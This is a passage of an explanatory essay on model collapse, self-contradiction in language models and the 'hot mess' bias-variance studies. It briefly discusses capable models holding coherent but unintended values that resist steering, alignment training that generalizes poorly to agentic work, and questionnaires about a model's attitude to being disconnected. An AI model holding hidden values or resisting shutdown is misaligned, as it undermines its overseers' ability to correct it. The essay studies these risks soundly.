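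They measured the decline using perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the articles before this training and 34 after training on the real articles. For later generations trained without any original data, the paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read the graph in an earlier version of the paper as a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's perplexity, which fits the first meaning better. On either reading, the later models still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m did before this training.

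The sample text looks worse than one would expect from these figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model wrote about jackrabbits with different-colored tails. Later generations produced more text that had a high probability under the first model, as expected when rare cases are lost, but they also produced some that the first model would almost never have generated. When each new generation's training data included a random 10 percent of the original data, the decline was minor.

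The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline faster. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unusual text even when the model has learned it.

### Keeping the old data

In the bell curve example and the harsher version of the *Nature* experiment, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new data to the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on a dataset of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained either on that alone or on the original and all the generated data so far.

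The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when new synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Part of the advantage of accumulation could come from the larger dataset, so another experiment replaced the data each generation with an ever larger, entirely synthetic dataset. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Models that generate the shapes of molecules gave similar results. Image models trained on faces slowly got worse even when the data accumulated, and stopped generating details such as glasses.

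For a simple linear model, the difference can be worked out exactly. Every generation adds fresh random noise of the same size. With replacement, each model inherits all the earlier noise and adds its own, so after n generations the squared error is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, the data from generation i is only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The error relative to the first model is

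1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The last column of the table shows the error if every new batch had been real data.

| Generations | Data replaced | Data accumulated | All data real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulation therefore prevents the runaway decline, but the synthetic data adds nothing useful here, and a model trained on the same amount of real data would be far better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same objection to accumulation. Accumulation makes just as sharp a difference in the bell curve example. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, starting with 100 real samples and never discarding data, the expected variance stays at at least 98 percent of the original, however many generations follow.

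### Fresh data and shared mistakes

Data from the web usually includes new human writing, which developers can't reliably separate from the rest. Turgeman and Tirer analyze this case for a bell curve, keeping all the data and treating real and synthetic samples alike. The fitted curve converges to the true one if a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small that share is. Convergence is slower once more than half of each batch is synthetic. When 90 percent is synthetic, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as many generations, rather than twice as many when most of the data is real.

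Other results are less encouraging. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier research implied, and a small fixed share is not enough.

Some of this disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

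The type of error matters too. The reassuring results assume that each generation's errors are random and partly cancel out, whereas the critics' premise is about mistakes that models repeat. Suppose every model writes discounts that are on average 1 percentage point higher than those it learned from. With replacement, the average is 99 points too high after 100 generations. With accumulation and no new real data, the excess is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4 points, and it grows without limit, though very slowly.

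New real data limits this excess. The average settles a third of a point too high if a quarter of every batch is synthetic, 9 points too high if 90 percent is, and a thousandth of a point too high if 0.1 percent is. More data of the same mixture never removes even that last error, which may be why a tiny synthetic share can halt improvement in theory, but in this example the error is too small to notice.

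### Filtering by a verifier

Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety. When a verifier rejected poor images in each round, the digits became sharper and eventually looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

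The improvement is possible because the verifier has information that the model lacks. In Yi and colleagues' analysis of a linear model, repeated filtering moves the model towards what the verifier treats as correct. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and can reverse. A filter that accepts 15 percent as a normal discount would keep the mistaken offers in the archive and might remove the correct ones.

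Filtering may not preserve rare cases either. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which selecting the outputs that people prefer raises the average score but eventually destroys variety. Still, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unverified data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset.

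### How much of the web is model-made

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Since early 2025, the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6 percent on the most central sites, which many other important sites link to, and 27.5 percent on the least central.

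Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) puts the AI-written share of English-language pages at only 10 percent in July 2026, though it used one of the same detectors. The difference probably comes partly from method, since Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes and left out pages with very little text. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, Pew's figure was 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), and those pages aren't a random sample.

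The content of this text matters as much to the critics' argument as its quantity. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined websites first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, about 35 percent of new sites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. These sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were. However, factual errors were not significantly more common in months with more AI text. So far, the web shows more of the narrowing involved in model collapse than of the spread of mistakes described in premise 4.

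### What laboratories do

Leading laboratories don't fully replace their training data with model output, as the harshest experiments do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and they presume that both human and machine text accumulated. Schaeffer and colleagues consider full replacement unrealistic because text from before 2022 is still available in web archives, but two of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their judgment isn't independent.

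Laboratories also produce synthetic data on purpose. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. NVIDIA uses invented profiles of people in training its Nemotron models, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which covers the company's software for generating synthetic data. According to Yi and colleagues, developers rarely use such data raw and often filter it with grammar checkers, other models or human reviewers. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly pre-training, the first stage of learning from huge amounts of text. Later stages rely mostly on data made for the purpose or on feedback from a task.

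No published study seems to have traced a decline in a deployed model to synthetic training data. Turgeman and Tirer remark that generative models continue to improve dramatically. This is strong evidence against a general collapse but weaker evidence against a decline on rare cases, because average scores can rise while a model gets worse at an uncommon dialect or an unusual kind of contract. Schaeffer and colleagues, who think the danger of collapse is exaggerated, still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

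Premise 4 is therefore true when unfiltered model output replaces human data, and the damage happens fastest when the samples are small or favor likely text. It can also be true in a milder form when developers keep the old data, if successive models make the same mistake and the filter misses it. Large models trained on growing archives with fresh human text don't meet the first set of conditions, but they could meet the second for particular mistakes. In the pricing example, the wrong discount would probably matter little among thousands of correct offers, but much more if the same agent wrote most of the archive and misread the same clause every time.

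## Contradictions within one model

A model can contradict itself without picking up a mistake from its own notes, another model or its training data. Several researchers have described such contradictions as cognitive dissonance, a term from psychology. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, as summarized in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, which leads people to change their beliefs until they are consistent again. A belief can also conflict with an action. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who learn that smoking is harmful. Instead of stopping, they are likely to question the evidence or think of a chain-smoking grandmother who is 90.

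Researchers have used the phrase "cognitive dissonance" for several things that they can measure separately in language models: answers that cannot all be right, a gap between what a model's internal states encode and what it outputs, and attitudes that shift to fit an earlier act. A model's preferences or trained aims can also conflict. Tests can detect conflicts and changes, but not the discomfort that the phrase implies in psychology. Often the model has no occasion to reconcile two contradictory answers, because they come from separate conversations.

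### Contradictory answers

Adding "not" to a question is a simple test of consistency. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and asked them again in negated form. A model that knows the capital of Spain should answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" with a city other than Madrid. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model repeated its answer in 61 percent of cases and the largest in 37 percent. People rarely ask such questions, though, and a model might take the "not" for a typing error, so these rates probably overstate how often models mishandle negation in ordinary use.

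Negation in instructions can also lead to errors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites Elkins and Chun's study of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under simple negation and 100 percent under compound negation.

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested 350 logic questions in five versions each. One version might add a double negation ("Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?"). Another might replace "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

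| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because one wrong answer out of five is enough to fail. GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 98.7 percent of the questions that Gu and Chen had merely put into the passive voice, but on only 72.4 percent of those with a contrapositive. Its main difficulty was therefore with logical form rather than with rewording in general.

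More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negations from 50 to 94 percent but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92 to 20 percent. The model had begun to say, wrongly, that the answers to many of these questions could not be determined.

Ordinary rewording of a question affects individual answers much more than average accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reworded factual and math questions to 13 models, the newest from 2025, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy typically changed by 5 percentage points or less. Yet for up to 23 percent of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings.

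Not all of these differences are contradictions, because the grades for factual questions included "not attempted". On one set of hard questions, GPT-3.5 was right 9.1 percent of the time with the original wording and 6.8 percent by majority. The grade could therefore have changed between right and not right on at most 15.9 percent of the questions, but it differed on 21.8 percent. On at least 5.9 percent, then, the model must have switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, since human annotators agreed with the automatic equivalence check in 92 to 98 percent of cases.

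*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar level of instability: models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of questions when the questions were paraphrased. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent, though gaps remain. Training on reworded questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

### Probabilities that do not add up

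Probabilities allow a finer test because they must obey exact rules. Under the conjunction rule, two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone. In the English-language tests of *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5 percent of cases and Mistral Large in 10 percent. The same five models did much worse when a probability was expected to rise or fall steadily with the size of a dose, reversing the expected order in 28 to 33 percent of cases. That expectation is not a law of probability, so some of the reversals may be defensible. The conjunction rule may also have been easier for the models because it is a textbook example.

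Another rule, the law of total probability, connects a direct estimate with estimates for separate cases. Suppose a model puts the chance that a supplier is careful at 70 percent, the chance that a careful supplier delivers on time at 90 percent, and the chance that a careless one does at 50 percent. These answers commit it to

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78 percent

for a delivery on time. If it gives 70 percent when someone asks directly, it has contradicted itself.

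In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records, such as the past reports of a news source, and asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation. He measured the gap between the direct and the calculated answer in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the supplier example is 0.42. Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to distinguish gaps that persist from gaps that depend on the wording.

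| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because it comes from only some of the items and gives large gaps more weight. DeepSeek, for instance, was almost exact on most items but consistently off on a few.

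GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the rule by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had equal average gaps, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's would remain. The ranking is rough because it is based on 90 items. Models that reasoned more did not have smaller gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 16,900 for DeepSeek.

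All seven models were nearly consistent on synthetic items that stated every probability, where the task is a calculation. The gaps were largest when a model had to turn words like "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims, which is closer to what real decisions tend to involve.

Users can also use such contradictions to find many doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was at most 0.1. Part of this pattern is inevitable, since any contradiction implies an error.

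The size of a contradiction also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities, because the same model can give two different probabilities for the same statement. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the open model Qwen3.8-27B departed from this rule. The departure was 0.293 using the probability the network assigned to the first token of its answer, and 0.122 using the probability it wrote out.

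### What a probe reads inside a model

Researchers can bypass the output altogether with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal state. This state is the long list of numbers that the network computes on the way to an output. The researchers record it for many pairs of questions and answers, label each pair correct or incorrect, and fit one weight w to each number h. For a new pair, the probe multiplies every number by its weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

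P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

If the state had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.9 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5, z would be 1.7 and the probe would give the answer an 85 percent chance of being correct.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared such probes with the answers of two early language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On a collection of true and false statements, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4 percent of the time, close to chance, while the probe was right 71.0 percent of the time. On science questions, the probe was right 88.6 percent of the time and the model 84.1 percent. On general yes-or-no questions, the two were about equally accurate.

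Liu and colleagues found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases would fit the conclusion some earlier researchers had drawn from gaps between probes and model outputs, that a model may "know" the truth and state a falsehood. Only the true-or-false statements produced a significant number of these cases, and the probe also made many errors on those statements. More often, the model was confidently wrong where the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. Combining the two gave better results than the probe alone in four of six comparisons.

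The probe also had the advantage of having learned from labeled examples, which the model had not. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. Much of the apparent dissonance was therefore a difference between two ways of getting an answer out of the same network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that more elaborate maps of a model's internal states later generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

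A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Changing the internal state is a better test of whether the information is used. Yoon and colleagues calculated the average difference that negation makes to the internal state of Gemma 3 12B, and subtracted it while the model was processing negated questions. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

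They conclude that the model handles negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. If the model is very confident in the original answer, the suppression may be too weak. This explains the otherwise odd result that models repeated themselves more often on the questions they were most confident about. The contradiction can be explained by a signal for "not" that is weaker than the signal for "Madrid", without assuming that the model has hidden knowledge of the right reply.

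Qi (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, uses the term "cognitive dissonance" for the conflict between a model's earlier output and new input, such as a user's objection. The four models in the study varied a lot in how readily they gave way to such input, although none of them moved much towards clearly false health claims. In two open models, this variation was correlated with measures of internal uncertainty, but Qi leaves experiments that change the uncertainty to future work.

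### An essay about Putin

The closest test of cognitive dissonance copies a classic psychology experiment. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they defended, and according to the theory they should move further if they feel they chose to write the essay.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 50 positive and 50 negative essays about Vladimir Putin, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. After each essay, they told the model to disregard what it had written and rate Putin on four seven-point scales. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the essay's position, and the positive and negative groups differed by 3.8 standard deviations.

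In a second study of 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues told the model in half of the runs that it could choose freely which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they ordered the essay. Ratings of Putin in the positive and negative groups differed by 4.2 standard deviations when the model was offered a choice and 3.2 when it was not. Choice strengthened the effect by 0.98 standard deviations in the positive group but only 0.25 in the negative group. Lehr and colleagues attribute this imbalance to a slight tendency to rate Putin higher whenever the prompt offered a choice. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not account for the effect.

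Their claim that these effects are far larger than those in people is misleading. The human figures are relative to the differences between individuals, while the model figures are relative to the differences between runs of one model, which are probably much smaller.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and varied who wrote the essay. The ratings shifted even when the user supplied the essay, so the shift did not require the model to act against its views. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but with opinions rather than sums. Lehr and colleagues had considered that the essay might carry over into the ratings, and accepted that this might account for part of the shift.

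It does not by itself explain why the apparent choice mattered. Cummins and colleagues did not test this, and argue instead that small, arbitrary changes in a prompt can have large effects on a model's output. Offering a choice and giving an order also took two different prompts, so researchers would need to test many wordings of each to tell a response to choice from a response to particular words. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data refute the criticism and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

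It is also uncertain whether choice has this effect in people. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a replication with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote in favor of higher tuition fees became more favorable to them, but those given a choice shifted no more than those without one. GPT-4o may therefore have matched the textbook account of the experiment more closely than people do. Language models also do not show the pattern in every setting. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* put simulated people through three classic dissonance experiments, and those without a built-in psychological theory showed no attitude change in any of them.

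A model's stated opinion of a well-known person changed depending on an essay that it had clear instructions to ignore. This instability matters more to the critics' argument than its cause does.

### Preferences and trained aims

A model's preferences are coherent if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. A coherent model that prefers A to B and B to C must therefore prefer A to C. If the model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, its preferences would on average be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes.

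In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) examined models' choices across many scenarios and found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable. This counts against premise 5, but removing contradictions makes a system safer only if the values that remain are the ones people wanted. Mazeika and colleagues worry that a capable model may have consistent values that nobody intended, and that adjusting its outward behavior may not be enough to steer it.

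The Putin experiments and the sensitivity to prompts that Cummins and colleagues emphasize both give some reason to doubt how much stated preferences reveal. Faghih and colleagues cite one study in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If formatting can affect answers to questions that have a correct answer, it can presumably also affect which of two outcomes a model prefers.

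Both findings could be true. A model might rank outcomes coherently when the question format stays the same, but produce a different, equally coherent ranking when the format changes or an essay precedes the question. Averaging the choices over many formats would hide this difference. Coherence that rises with capability is therefore good evidence that a model's choices are not random, but weaker evidence that the same values govern its behavior in every context.

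Training meant to give a model good values can leave it with different dispositions in different settings. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model might then be scrupulous in conversations like those in its training but careless when it works as an agent. Its answers to questions about its values could still be consistent, since such questions also come up in conversation. Detecting the conflict would require comparing what the model says there with what it does elsewhere.

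### Fractured representations

One proposed cause of such contradictions is how networks store what they learn. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one piece of knowledge in several disconnected places, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. Fracture would explain why a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

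The direct evidence comes from small networks that each generate a single picture. Networks trained in the usual way drew the same picture as networks from an open-ended evolutionary search but were much less orderly inside, so good output does not guarantee a clean internal structure. Extending this finding to large language models is an extrapolation, since they learn from vastly more varied data, which might force them to reuse what they know. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms: two networks can give the same outputs on all the usual data and different ones once someone intervenes in the process behind the data. MIT's navigation model with the false map of New York is a possible example.

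Recent work on larger networks suggests less entanglement than many researchers had feared. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the estimate in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but in some ways overstated. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about fracture, because every neuron could have one clear job while several held separate and conflicting versions of the same fact.

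A model can also contradict itself when its representation of a concept is not fractured. When Gemma 3 12B handled a negation correctly, the "not" shifted its internal state in much the same direction whether the question was about facts, logic or an image. The average similarity to the mean direction was 0.853, where 1 would be identical. The model therefore seems to have one shared representation of negation, but it still gave 53 percent of the negated questions the same answer as the originals.

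## Different answers from the same model on repeated runs

Many contradictions in language models appear only when a question's wording, format or context changes. A model can also contradict itself when the input stays the same, because the system usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a pricing agent reads the same contract ten times, it may find a discount of 1.5 percent in nine runs and 15 percent in one. If 1.5 percent is correct, an agent that finds 15 percent in all ten runs is less accurate, even though its answers are consistent.

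### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the error of repeated answers into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a model answers a question with four options, A to D, 30 times. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and measure distances by adding up the squared differences. The error, meaning the average squared distance from the right answer, is then

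error = bias² + variance

If the model chooses the right answer, A, 12 times and D 18 times, its average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for D.

- Bias² is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72.
- Each wrong answer lies at a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the right one, and 60 percent of the answers are wrong, so the error is 1.2.
- The variance is the remainder, 0.48.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, here 0.48/1.2 = 0.4. It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

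| Answers in 30 runs (A is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D 30 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 12 times, D 18 times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A 27 times, D 3 times | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is right 27 times out of 30 is by far the most accurate, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. This is possible because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with an error of 0.4, of which 0.1 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.25. A model with an error of 0.1, of which 0.08 is variance, has an error-incoherence of 0.8, although both its bias and its variance are lower.

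If a run can only pass or fail a test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, which is the chance that a failed run would have passed on another try. A high value therefore helps anyone who can easily retry.

### The survey behind the idea

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He was responding to the fear that a superintelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue a wrong goal. In a footnote, he predicted that variance would account for more of such a system's unwanted behavior than bias would.

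His evidence was a survey of 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

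The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. The coherence question combined several ideas, including whether a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior and whether the entity undermines itself. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged that a clever entity may seem incoherent only because its plans are harder to understand. He also noted that a less coherent entity can be more effective. If its total capability grows tenfold while the share it applies coherently halves, it still achieves five times as much.

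### Longer runs vary more

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which used measurements instead of these opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions (the graduate-level science test GPQA and the broader MMLU), on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and on safety questionnaires that ask, for example, how a model regards being disconnected.

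Each model attempted every question or task 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt contained one of ten sets of example questions, with three attempts per set. Part of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt rather than chance.

On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. But question difficulty could explain the rise even if length itself did no harm. Models reason longer on harder questions, and accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. A model probably has a firm answer, right or wrong, to a question it answers quickly, so its few errors there tend to be the same every time. On a hard question, it may find several options plausible and choose different ones on different runs.

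To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length, so that both halves covered the same questions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. The same happened on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

It still doesn't follow that long reasoning makes answers vary. It might, because on many questions a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, whereas a long one can be found for almost any of them. But a run may also become long because the model has been going back and forth between options, in which case the length isn't causing the variation.

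Setting the amount of reasoning directly is a better test than comparing runs that happen to be short or long. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget allows more backtracking and correction. This is evidence against the idea that every extra step of reasoning adds noise, though the budget's effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

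### Mixed results on model size

The results for larger models are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, and compared models of different sizes within three open model families. On the easier questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest group, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3.

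The abstract of Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM calls this selective, because coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most experiments. On one benchmark, Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions.

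Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem. The size comparison uses a logarithmic measure of distance instead of squared differences. With single-letter answers, that measure counts nearly all the error on a question as variance whenever the model's most common answer is right. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.000, and one that gives the same wrong answer that often scores 0.125. Squared distances would give 0.89 and 0.11, so changing the formula would hardly help.

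Graham and colleagues show that, over a whole set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model is given 100 questions. It gets 50 wrong in the same way every time and answers each of the others correctly 80 percent of the time. In one run, about 10 answers differ from its usual ones and 60 are wrong, so it scores about 0.17. A large model gets 5 wrong in the same way every time and answers each of the other 95 correctly 95 percent of the time. About 5 of its answers differ from its usual ones, half as many as for the small model. But only about 10 are wrong, so its score is about 0.5, three times as high.

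Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, both on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions and on GPQA. Larger models are therefore more consistent in the ordinary sense, and their error-incoherence probably rises because their consistent mistakes disappear. This problem can't easily explain the finding about length, because accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, which should have lowered error-incoherence.

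### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of network size on a task they could control completely. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions by taking short steps downhill. They then trained networks of the type used in language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate its steps. Each network then had to take 2,048 steps, continuing each time from wherever its own earlier steps had led, like the car that learned from a careful driver.

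Error-incoherence rose over the course of a run. Larger networks had much lower bias than smaller ones but only somewhat lower variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

"Variance" has a different meaning here. The networks always chose the most probable token, so repeating a run from the same starting point would give the same result, and the variance must come from the different starting points. The small networks also had high bias because they lost the path and stopped moving. RobertM objects that this lack of ability is not the same as a tendency to pursue the wrong goal, and the experiment does not separate the two. The experiment is better evidence about compounding, because the task stays the same throughout the run, but results from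 networks this small are weak evidence about a modern agent that can notice and correct a mistake.

### What averaging removes

Variance has a simple remedy that does not work for bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities from E answers at a time, with E up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change, as theory predicts for independent runs:

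error = bias² + variance/E

For the model in the earlier example that chose D 18 times out of 30, averaging 32 answers reduces the error only from 1.2 to about 0.74, because most of that error is bias. For the model that was right 27 times, the error falls from 0.2 to about 0.03. High error-incoherence therefore means that combining repeated answers, for instance by voting, can remove much of the error, as long as this happens before any answer takes effect. The pricing agent, for example, can compare several drafts of an offer, but only before it sends one.

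### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

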